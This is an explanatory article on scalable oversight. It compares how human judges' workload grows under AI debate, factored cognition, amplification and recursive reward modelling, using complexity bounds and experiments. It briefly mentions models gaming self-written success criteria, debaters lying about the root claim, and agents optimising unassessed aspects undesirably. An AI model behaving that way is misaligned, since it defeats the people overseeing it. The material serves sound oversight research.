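# How a judge's workload grows with the size of the argument tree in AI debate and recursive decomposition

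## Argument trees, judges and how workload is counted

AI debate and recursive decomposition are two methods for checking an AI system's answer when it is too long or difficult for a person to check whole. Both repeatedly break the main claim into smaller claims until each is simple enough for a person, called the judge, to evaluate. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising AI systems with limited human attention, including systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors.

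A long legal contract shows why splitting a claim into subclaims can help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes an AI system that writes contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one contract does what the client wanted, and training the system takes judgements on many of them. Skimming is risky, since small errors can matter a great deal. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas. But a lawyer who is given only a few lines can usually tell quickly whether they contain a mistake. Splitting the contract into subclaims therefore turns a question that would take too long to answer into a great many short ones, though it does not by itself reduce the total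 work.

### The parts of the tree

The claim and its pieces form an argument tree. The main claim, "this contract does what the client asked for", is the root at the top. It is divided into subclaims ("the payment terms are right", "the liability terms are right"), which have subclaims of their own. A leaf is a subclaim that nobody breaks down further and that the judge should be able to settle directly, such as "the cap in clause 14 covers late delivery". The depth d is the number of levels below the root, and the width q is the number of subclaims under each claim that isn't a leaf. A balanced tree, in which every branch has the same depth, has q^d leaves.

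An aggregation rule connects each claim to the subclaims beneath it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a simple procedure that takes a claim, its q subclaims and a yes or no for each subclaim, and returns a yes or no for the claim. The procedure must return the right answer whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. All parties agree on the rule before the debate starts, although the tree usually takes shape during the debate. A debater who proposes a breakdown that is invalid under the rule loses immediately.

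The contract falls under the strictest rule, "all must be true" (logical AND), because one bad clause can spoil the whole. Li and colleagues also consider a majority rule. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. If a debater says that 66 of 99 papers do, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be bad for the conclusion to fail. If the debater says 50 of 99, one bad paper is enough. The effect of a single mistake therefore depends on the rule and, under the majority rule, on the margin.

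This definition assumes that the combining step is infallible, which may not hold for real evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) look at safety assessments that rest on many separate research results. These results share methods and assumptions, so their uncertainties are correlated. Combining them as if they were independent can lead to a badly overconfident conclusion even when no single result is wrong.

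A verdict is one human decision on one claim or one step. Theoretical papers model the human as an oracle, a black box that takes in a question and returns yes or no, and call each verdict a query to the human-judgement oracle. In the trees that Li and colleagues study, one query settles each leaf, and the oracle's answer is treated as the truth about that leaf. This is a large simplification, since Bowkis and colleagues describe research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Splitting such a task helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole.

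The running example is a balanced binary tree (q = 2) of depth 10, in which every subclaim must be true for the root to be true. It has 2^10 = 1,024 leaves and 1,023 claims above them, including the root, for a total of 2,047 nodes.

The same kind of tree arises naturally from any step-by-step computation, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The root is the claim that every step is correct. Its two subclaims are that the first half is correct and that the second half is, and the halving continues until each leaf covers a single step. A computation of 1,024 steps takes ten halvings. Doubling it to 2,048 steps doubles the number of leaves but adds only one level. Most of the hope for saving the judge's time comes from the tree's depth growing so much more slowly than its number of leaves.

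The same 1,024 leaves can also hang from a wider and shallower tree:

| Width | Depth | Leaves | Claims above the leaves | Nodes in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 2,047 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,024 | 341 | 1,365 |
| 32 | 2 | 1,024 | 33 | 1,057 |

It is harder for a person to decide whether 32 subclaims together establish a claim than whether two do. A count of nodes leaves out this difference, so it makes the widest tree seem the easiest to check.

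### Two ways of using it

The most direct way to judge an argument tree is to check all of it. Factored cognition means splitting a task into small parts and giving each part to someone who sees only that part. Li and colleagues put the brute-force workload at q^d queries, one for every leaf, which comes to 1,024 verdicts in the running example. If people must also confirm that each pair of subclaims supports the claim above it, the total rises to 2,047. People can also work elsewhere in the tree. In iterated amplification, a training method from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person chooses the subquestions, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compares this kind of decomposition to a breadth-first search, in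 which the whole task stays open until every subproblem is solved.

The other way is to let two AI systems lead the judge to one place in the tree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The full argument for the right answer may be the entire tree, but the judge sees only one path from the root to a leaf. In the running example, that path contains eleven claims, only one of them a leaf. The path is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters play well, which the formal guarantees assume. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Obfuscation*, illustrate the descent with a large code change. The reviewing system says that a function returns the wrong value for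 some input. The coding system defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production machines run a different version from the one documented. A person can then look up the version number without having understood the rest of the change.

### Five costs that go by the name of workload

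A claim that a protocol requires little work from the judge can refer to any of four quantities. A fifth quantity, the debaters' computation, is not part of the judge's workload. Published results use different quantities, so often they can't be compared directly even when they look similar.

The simplest measure of workload is the number of verdicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it in their 2023 result, in which the number of queries to human judgement stays fixed however long the computation grows. In the running example, the whole tree requires 1,024 leaf verdicts and a single path requires one. This measure counts a two-minute verdict the same as a two-hour one. The 2023 paper partly makes up for this by reporting the judge's running time separately, and that time grows with the length of the question put to the human.

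In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure workload by how many bits the judge has to read. Their "debate query complexity" is the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. For a question that a circuit of two-input logic gates can answer, they prove that the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus three, is enough. Combining the leaves of the running example takes 1,023 AND gates, so the judge needs about 13 bits. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value doesn't match its inputs. The judge reads ten bits to identify that gate, one for its claimed value and two for the values feeding into it, and then makes a single comparison. The measure excludes the more than a thousand other values in the transcript, which the judge never reads.

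Irving and colleagues measured the judge's workload in pixels. In their experiment, two agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was a trained image classifier that saw only a few of the pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment had no human judge, and it is hard to see how to convert either pixels or bits into minutes of a lawyer's time.

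The judge's workload also depends on how many times the protocol is run. One run may not settle much, because the debater looking for a flaw may miss it. In the example of the 99 papers, Li and colleagues have the challenger pick at random among the papers that the other side says are supportive. If the overall claim is false, each pick has about a one in four chance of landing on a bad paper. Each run ends in a single verdict, but it takes eleven runs to have a better than 95% chance of catching the false claim.

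Disagreement among human judges can similarly mean that a single disputed step takes many verdicts to resolve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol has a version for this case, which they illustrate with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One debater leaves out a study and estimates a three in four chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. If the opponent objects, a group of raters judges the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

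Training requires a very large number of debates, so the judges' workload is the total number of verdicts they give over the whole run. For illustration, suppose a run has a million debates, each needing one verdict. People would give a million verdicts if they judged every debate, but only ten thousand if they judged one in a hundred and a model trained to predict their decisions judged the rest. Irving and colleagues proposed such a predictor because human time is expensive. They expected it to need less training data than the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

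Christiano and colleagues used the same device in iterated amplification. Their system learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The ratio is encouraging, but it comes from five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the human. Figures from practice are harder to find. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

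None of the four measures above includes the debaters' computation. Li and colleagues note that applying the 2023 protocol to an argument tree cuts the number of human queries to one, but the running time remains proportional to q^d, which they consider infeasible in most cases. In the running example, the judge gives one verdict while a debater still works through all 1,024 leaves, so the protocol moves the work from a person to a machine. That may be a very good trade for a tree with a thousand leaves, but twenty more levels would give the tree about a billion.

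*Avoiding Obfuscation*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, focuses on the debaters' work, which depends heavily on the tree's width, q. One debater has to estimate probabilities for every combination of answers to the q subclaims, and the bound on its work contains the factor q × 2^(3q). That factor is 128 for a binary tree and more than ten billion for a tree of width 10. Wide, shallow trees need few combining steps but would require far too much work from the debaters, so the proof treats q as a small constant that does not grow with the problem.

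## Checking the whole tree in factored cognition

Without debaters to point out a flaw, people have to go through the argument tree node by node, and their workload is the number of nodes. A balanced tree has one root, q claims on the level below it, q² on the next level, and so on down to the q^d leaves:

N = 1 + q + q² + … + q^d

Multiplying both sides by q moves every term up by one power. Subtracting the original sum then cancels everything except q^(d+1) and 1, so (q − 1)N = q^(d+1) − 1. For any width of two or more, this gives

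N = (q^(d+1) − 1) / (q − 1)

The running example has q = 2 and d = 10, so N = 2^11 − 1 = 2,047.

Making the tree one level deeper puts a new root above q copies of the old tree, so the new count is qN + 1. Adding one more subclaim under each claim multiplies the number of leaves by ((q + 1)/q)^d, which depends heavily on the depth. The two changes have very different effects on the three trees with 1,024 leaves:

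| Tree | Nodes now | With one more level | With one more subclaim per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 2, depth 10 | 2,047 | 4,095 | 88,573 |
| Width 4, depth 5 | 1,365 | 5,461 | 3,906 |
| Width 32, depth 2 | 1,057 | 33,825 | 1,123 |

Adding a level to the binary tree doubles the judge's work, but splitting each claim three ways instead of two multiplies it by 43. In the wide, shallow tree, splitting each claim into a few more subclaims adds little work, but adding a level adds a lot.

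### Why the combining steps need verdicts too

Almost half the nodes in the running example are combining steps, where subclaims support the claim above them. These steps belong in the count even though a computer can apply the rule "all must be true" once the leaves have answers, because the judge still has to check that the subclaims were the right ones. If someone splits "this contract does what the client asked for" into payment terms and liability terms but forgets about termination, every leaf may be true while the contract is still wrong.

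In a debate, the opponent has a reason to attack a bad breakdown, but in a full check a person has to decide whether each claim's two subclaims establish it. At two minutes each, the 2,047 verdicts take about 68 hours, or somewhat less if one verdict can serve several branches that share a subclaim. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

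The idealised version of this procedure is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who may consult further copies. The running example has one copy for each node. Each copy sees a single claim and at most two answers from below, and gives one verdict. If all the copies on a level work at the same time, the check takes eleven rounds but still requires 2,047 verdicts. The research organisation Ought has tried having real people judge arguments one step at a time in this way.

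Nobody could provide a copy of the person for every node in a large HCH tree, since a binary tree of depth 99 has about 10^30 nodes. The copies would also have to find good ways to break down each question, and they might all miss a good breakdown that exists. HCH is mainly useful as a target. It specifies the answer that a careful person would reach with unlimited help, and methods that need fewer resources try to reproduce that answer.

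### Letting a model give most of the verdicts

Iterated amplification is one such method. A person, H, splits each question into pieces, and an AI system, X, answers them. H combines X's answers, and X learns from the result to answer the whole question directly. At first X's replies are useless, so H can only answer questions that need no help, and X learns those. H can then answer questions that break down into the ones X has learned, and X learns these too. Each round of training can add about one level to the tree, but H never works with more than one level at a time.

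X's answer to a subquestion replaces all the human work in the branch below it. H would still have to take part in every training example, so Christiano and colleagues added a second model, H′, to imitate H. H′ learns from transcripts which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers, and then produces the training examples in H's place.

One of the paper's toy tasks was to apply the same shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. H's step hardly varies. To find where an item ends up after 2k shuffles, H asks where it is after k shuffles, then where k more would take it. Training the system on this task took 7,000 calls to the hand-written H. The most demanding of the five tasks, finding the shortest path through a network, took 24,000. Those totals cover the whole training run, after which X can answer new questions without calling H. According to the paper, realistic tasks are likely to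 need far more calls.

Amplification moves some of the work to the machines. It took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning, because every training answer requires several calls to X and H′. The finished system doesn't contain the tree, and Christiano and colleagues note that X may solve a problem in a completely different way from the breakdown it was trained on. They count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. But a judge who doubts one of X's answers has no record of leaves to check.

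In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, a person rates some of an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system trains on those predictions. This fails when an output is too long or technical for the person to rate. In the recursive version, an agent trained on a simpler task helps the person rate the next agent. Their example is an AI system that writes a fantasy novel. Helper agents give the person a plot summary, notes on how the characters develop and a grammar check, so the person doesn't have to read the whole book. People trained these helpers earlier by rating their work.

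People still give ratings at every stage, but they do a smaller share of the evaluation each time. The total number of ratings depends on how many agents they train, and no longer on how many nodes the tree has. If each of ten agents in a chain needed 5,000 ratings (invented figures), people would give 50,000 in total, whether the trees had a thousand nodes or a billion.

This only works if the evaluation covers everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the task, the new agent might optimise it in an undesirable direction. They also leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. If the errors stay bounded, they suggest, one could argue that the whole chain is safe by something like mathematical induction. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds it premature to rank recursive reward modelling against debate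 for agents in production.

### What a random sample can miss

Both methods assume that the model's verdict on an unchecked claim is the one a person would have given. This is reasonable if the unchecked claims resemble the checked ones. Christiano and colleagues state that the training questions must cover both the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up along the way. Training examples may not cover an unusual clause in a contract, for instance. In a tree of 2,047 claims, a model that matches the person on 99.9% of them will still get about two wrong.

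People can check a random sample of the model's verdicts as a safeguard. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 leaves is false and the model has marked it as true. A person who checks n different leaves at random has an n/1,024 chance of checking the false one. The table compares this case with one in which 102 leaves, about a tenth, are false.

| Leaves checked | Chance of catching the one false leaf | Chance of catching at least one of 102 |
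|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.8% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 48.8% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a single false leaf, the person would have to check 973 of them, which saves almost no work. Random checks are better suited to estimating how common errors are. For example, a hundred checks that find no false leaf are strong evidence that fewer than about 30 leaves are false. That would be enough if the root only needed a clear majority of the leaves to be true, but when it needs all of them, the person still doesn't know whether any leaf is false.

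Checking the combining steps doesn't help find the false leaf, because at each one the person takes the answers from below as given and decides only whether they support the claim. Spreading the 100 checks over all 2,047 nodes lowers the chance of catching the false leaf to 4.9%.

### The book summaries of 2021

OpenAI built an early system of this kind that worked on a large, realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. An average book's tree had about 200 leaves, 20 nodes on the level above, and usually one more level before the final summary.

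People supervised single nodes by either writing a summary themselves or choosing the better of two that the model had written, and they gave about 100,000 such labels. Reading a whole book took them over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took over an hour more. That is more than 50 times as long as labeling a single node, so they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the same time.

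This saving came from labelling only some of the nodes and relying on the model to generalise to the others, not from splitting the book up alone. Wu and colleagues estimate that it takes 2.5 minutes to read a leaf passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. At that rate, making one comparison at each of the 200 leaves takes more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and summarising it.

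The model generalised surprisingly well. A version trained only on the first group of leaves in each book and the node directly above them, around 6% of the tree, summarised whole books about as well as models trained on nodes from the entire tree. Matching those models is a modest achievement, however, because the full-tree training had disappointed the researchers. Readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven, and on average its summaries were significantly worse than those written by people.

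Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because errors from lower levels accumulated on the way to the root. The labellers could not prevent this, since they judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it. Some mistakes were hard to detect without more context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for "their hand", and the model, which had only that passage, took this for a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance.

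### Recursive systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems build much deeper trees, mostly without human verdicts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long input outside the model's working text and let the model write programs that call a language model on pieces of it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how this isolates each subproblem, which gets its own local text and returns only its answer to the level above. This is very close to factored cognition with a model in place of each human.

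Running such a tree is cheap. On a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 76 with three levels of calls to a smaller model, at an average cost of 39 cents per question. More depth did not always help. On questions about code, the score fell from 66 with two levels to 58 with three. Zhang and colleagues graded only the final answers, so these results don't show how often the intermediate steps were right.

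Training a model to delegate well requires a score for each step. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to fill every node in trees up to ten levels deep. Each node earns a reward for completing its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus based on how many of its subtasks succeeded. In a crafting game, a program can check every subtask exactly. No such program exists for long documents, so another language model, GPT-5-mini, judges the subtasks.

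Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* that calling even an automated judge throughout the tree "scales poorly", so they have the model do the judging itself. Before the model hands over a subtask, it writes a list of weighted criteria for success, and afterwards it scores the result against that list. The model could easily learn to write criteria that are too easy to meet, so the researchers run the same subtask several times, have a program or an outside judge determine which attempts succeeded, and reward the model for criteria that rank the successes above the failures. The method beat strong recursive systems by an average of 5.4 points on one benchmark and 13.1 on another.

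This saves work in the same way H′ did in 2018, since an evaluator learns from some nodes and scores the rest, but it now learns from a program or another model instead of a person. That works for tasks whose final answer can be verified, which are the kind Lyu and colleagues tested. Their tests give little indication of how many human verdicts people would need before trusting a tree whose root nobody can check. For sufficiently powerful systems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise proposes using AI for oversight rather than relying purely on people.

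A few systems still put a question to a person at every leaf. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree to find out what someone wants from a new website. At each leaf the user picks or ranks a few options, or says they don't know or don't care. GPT-5's specification then met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. In most of these tests, another AI system played the user. The questions also concern the user's own wishes, which are much easier to judge than whether a legal clause is sound. Zhou and colleagues say the tree can keep growing as long as the user can bear the mental load, but in a balanced tree that load still rises with q^d.

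## Checking one path in debate

In a debate about the running example, the judge gives one leaf verdict instead of 1,024, because one debater tells them where to look. The first debater, Alice, claims that the contract does what the client asked for. She splits this into two subclaims, that the payment terms are right and that the liability terms are right. The second debater, Bob, has to say which is false. He picks the liability terms, Alice splits that claim in two, and Bob picks again. After ten picks they reach a leaf, say "the cap in clause 14 covers late delivery". The judge reads clause 14. Alice wins the whole debate if the cap covers late delivery, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

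Suppose the contract is faulty. The root is true only if every subclaim is true, so at least one of Alice's first two subclaims is false, and Bob can pick it. The same holds at every level below, so Bob can always reach a false leaf. If the contract is fine, all 1,024 leaves are true and Alice wins whichever path Bob picks. The honest debater therefore wins in both cases, provided that Bob can identify a false subclaim at each level when the contract is faulty. If only one leaf were false and he picked at random, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

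On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on early debate experiments at OpenAI, described one debater as having an argument tree in their head and the other as walking through it to look for a flawed leaf. If the second debater would have found a flaw if there were one, but ends at a sound leaf, the judge can be confident about the whole tree.

Some claims are true if any one of their subclaims is true. For example, "The client has cover for late delivery" is true if either clause 14 or the insurance schedule provides it. Alice should pick the subclaim, because she can pick a true one if she is honest but has only false ones to pick from if she is lying. In general, the side that needs just one example to make its case should choose.

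Irving and colleagues illustrate the path with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Other points, such as Bali's nicer beaches, never come up. A judge who stopped as soon as they felt sure might choose Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's reply, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. Debaters also can't change their answers. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

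The judge doesn't need to see the other paths because both debaters chose their best moves. Similarly, an amateur who can't judge the moves in a Go game between two professionals can still get a good idea of which player is stronger by watching that one game. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can establish whether it holds in a particular setting.

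### What debate can settle in principle

Irving and colleagues also asked how far debate could go if both debaters had unlimited computing power. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows like a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³, rather than doubling with every extra bit. On its own, the program can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one system gives it a proposed solution, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. As far as anyone knows, a rebuttal from a second system extends the range again, and so does each further round.

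If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially with n, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The mathematics is much older than the proposal to use it on AI systems. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, traces it to work by Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976.

Counting primes is one of the examples from 2018. Suppose Alice says that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 below 512 and 75 from 512 up. If her two numbers add up to 173, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half, and after ten rounds she is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge has done ten small additions and now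 checks one number. With numbers of up to 100 bits, there are about 10^30 candidates, but the debate takes only 100 rounds.

But Bob has to know the true counts. The best method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 10^15 steps at 100 bits, roughly the square root of the number of candidates. The theorem leaves out this work because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning systems to reach all of PSPACE.

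The theorem also limits the judge's work only loosely, to polynomial time. A judge who takes n³ steps on an n-bit input is within that limit, but would need 10^18 steps for a contract a million bits long, far more than a person could manage.

### How few bits the judge can read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced this loose limit with a count in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They treat a question as a function f that takes n input bits and returns yes or no. One debater argues for yes and the other for no, and they take turns writing bits for a number of rounds fixed in advance. The judge then reads bits one at a time from the input or the transcript, and can choose each one based on those already read. The debate query complexity of f, DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still guarantee that, on every input, the debater with the right answer can make the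 judge reach it, whatever the opponent writes.

Input bits count towards the total. In the running example, the input has 1,024 bits, one for each leaf, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Reading an input bit therefore corresponds to giving a verdict on a leaf.

If f is written as a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates, following one path down the circuit gives the bound DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1. The debater arguing for no picks which input to follow at each AND gate, since one 0 is enough to make the gate output 0. The debater arguing for yes picks at each OR gate, since one 1 is enough to make it output 1.

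If the right answer is no, the debater arguing for no can keep the walk on gates whose true value is 0. At an AND gate, he picks an input that is 0. At an OR gate, both inputs are 0, so the walk stays on a 0 whichever one his opponent picks. The walk therefore ends at an input bit of 0. If the right answer is yes, the same reasoning with the roles swapped leads to an input bit of 1. The judge reads the picks to find the final input bit, then reads that bit and gives it as the answer. In the running example, Bob makes ten left-or-right picks and the judge reads one leaf, for a total of 11 bits.

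The other bound, DQC(f) ≤ log2(number of gates) + 3, comes from cross-examination, in which Alice writes down every gate's value and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice is lying about the root, such a gate must exist. If every gate followed from its inputs, the bottom gates would be right because their inputs are the real leaves, then the gates above them would be right, and so on up to the root. If Alice is honest, every gate passes the check.

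In the running example the judge reads 13 bits, and how many of them need a leaf verdict depends on where Alice lied. If she wrote 1 for the gate just above the false leaf, the gate's two input bits are leaves, and the judge has to give a verdict on each. If she correctly wrote 0 there but switched to 1 further up, the judge only compares three values that Alice wrote and doesn't have to give a verdict on any leaf.

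A balanced binary tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 gates, so the bounds are d + 1 bits for walking down the tree and d + 3 bits for cross-examination. Cross-examination saves bits when a circuit is deep for its size, as in a lopsided tree.

| Circuit | Bits read when walking down | Bits read in cross-examination | Gate values Alice writes for cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, depth 10 | 11 | 13 | 1,023 |
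| Balanced binary tree, depth 20 | 21 | 23 | about a million |
| Balanced binary tree, depth 30 | 31 | 33 | about a billion |
| A million gates, depth 1,000 | 1,001 | 23 | a million |

In the running example, the judge must read at least 11 bits under any protocol. The first bit the judge reads is always in the same place, the second is in one of two places (depending on the first), the third is in one of four, and so on. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads ten bits can therefore look at no more than 1,023 different places. Any of the 1,024 leaves might be the one that makes the contract faulty, so the judge has to be able to look at every one of them, and a judge who reads only ten bits can't do that. The same argument shows that the judge must read more than log2(n) bits for any function that depends on all n of its input bits.

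### Judges who read at random

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge saves little by picking bits at random, although random sampling often saves work when an occasional error is acceptable. Even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time, they must read at least log2(n) − 3 bits in the worst case, which is 7 bits in the running example. For balanced binary trees of any depth, random sampling saves at most four bits.

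The proof uses pairs of cases that differ in one leaf. Suppose every leaf is true in one case, and only leaf 600 is false in the other. A lying Bob in the first case can write exactly what an honest Bob would write in the second, so the transcripts are identical and the judge can tell the cases apart only by looking at leaf 600. There is a pair like this for each of the 1,024 leaves. Whatever random choices a judge makes, with six bits they can reach at most 63 leaves. For each remaining pair, they give the same answer in both cases and are wrong in one of them, so across all the pairs they are wrong almost half the time.

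An older theorem seems to contradict this. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove that debates can settle every PSPACE question for a judge who reads only a constant number of bits of the debate and flips a number of coins proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. Drucker later showed that these debates can be short, with a length little more than the size of the circuit for an ordinary judge who reads the whole debate.

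The two results differ in which bits they count. Condon and colleagues count only the bits the judge reads from the debate, not those it reads from the input. In the running example, the input consists of the 1,024 leaf verdicts, so the judge could check every leaf without any of that work being counted. Their method is also a problem because it builds on the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem fails when a computation has to consult a black box, and they model human judgement as a black box.

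### Letting the debaters do the judging too

The main theorem of *Debate is efficient with your time* connects the number of bits to the 2018 result. The functions debate can decide with O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computer also consult an instruction sheet of polynomial length, which is the same for all questions of a given length.

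To show that a judge needs to read only O(log n) bits to decide any function in PSPACE/poly, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with the 2018 form of debate, in which the judge runs a polynomial-time program on everything the debaters wrote. They turn this program into a circuit with m gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads only the log2(m) + 3 bits needed to check that gate, and the debaters do the rest of the judge's computation.

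The proof in the other direction starts with a judge who reads a × log2(n) bits, for some constant a. Such a judge can look at fewer than n^a different places, so a table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks next after each possible series of answers. The debate can also be short, because the debaters can skip any round that the judge never reads. If an honest debater needs a reply from a skipped round, they can make one up, since their strategy has to work against any reply. An ordinary debate of polynomial length, given this table as instructions, therefore gives the same answers.

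Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, whatever the computational complexity of the problem. Twenty is log2 of a million, which is roughly the minimum for any function that depends on its whole input. But their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, which affects the constant factor that O(log n) omits. If the judge's program has n² gates, the bound is 43 queries, and with n³ gates it is 63. Even a program with n^10 gates would need only about 200, so the number of queries stays small in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that 20 are enough for every problem.

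The judge may still need to read only close to 20 bits for many problems, and it would be very hard to prove that more are needed. If someone showed that a problem in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check, needs at least log2(n) + 6 bits, the cross-examination bound would imply that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem in NP is about 5n gates.

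### One verdict or log n bits

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already used the same idea in 2023 to limit the number of human verdicts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about that work, gives the protocol in three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever a step calls for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
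3. The judge checks that step, with at most one question to a person.

In the running example, Alice writes 2,047 lines, one for each leaf and one for each claim above the leaves. If the contract is faulty but she says it's fine, at least one line must be wrong, because she either mispredicted a verdict on a leaf or combined her answers wrongly. Bob finds that line by going through the computation himself. The person has to answer a question only if the line Bob picks calls for human judgement.

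"One verdict" and "log n bits" measure the same procedure in different ways. Identifying the disputed line among 2,047 takes 11 bits, and a person then gives one verdict on that line. Doubling the number of leaves adds one bit to the line number, but the person still gives only one verdict. In the 2023 theorem, the number of human queries is likewise fixed, while the judge's running time grows in proportion to l × log T, where T is the number of steps in the computation and l is the length of the question put to the person.

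In a tree with a billion leaves, the line number would have ten digits, which a person can read in a few seconds. Nearly all the human work is in reaching the verdict, which the theory treats as a single step.

An honest debater in this protocol has to run the computation only about once, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because every false transcript contains a wrong line. Alice can also propose her own solution. If someone asks whether caffeine helps students learn, she can write a research plan, justify each step and carry it out, and Bob can challenge any line of this work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend people to give verdicts only during training. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs, but people trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

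### The work that these counts leave out

The bit counts in *Debate is efficient with your time* assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. To choose a branch at the root of the running example, Bob has to know which half of the contract contains the bad clause, and without a shortcut he may have to check nearly every leaf to find out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound holds when debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models would need so few bits.

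The 2023 protocol gives a better account of the debaters' work, but it requires Alice to write out every step in a form that a person could judge. Li and colleagues note that it solves a more limited class of problems than the 2018 debates with unlimited debaters. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a version of the steps that people can judge should exist in principle, since human judgement is itself a kind of computation. That version could still be far too long to write down. An AI system may have learned quick rules of thumb from its training data, and justifying one of them might take as many steps as there are items in that data.

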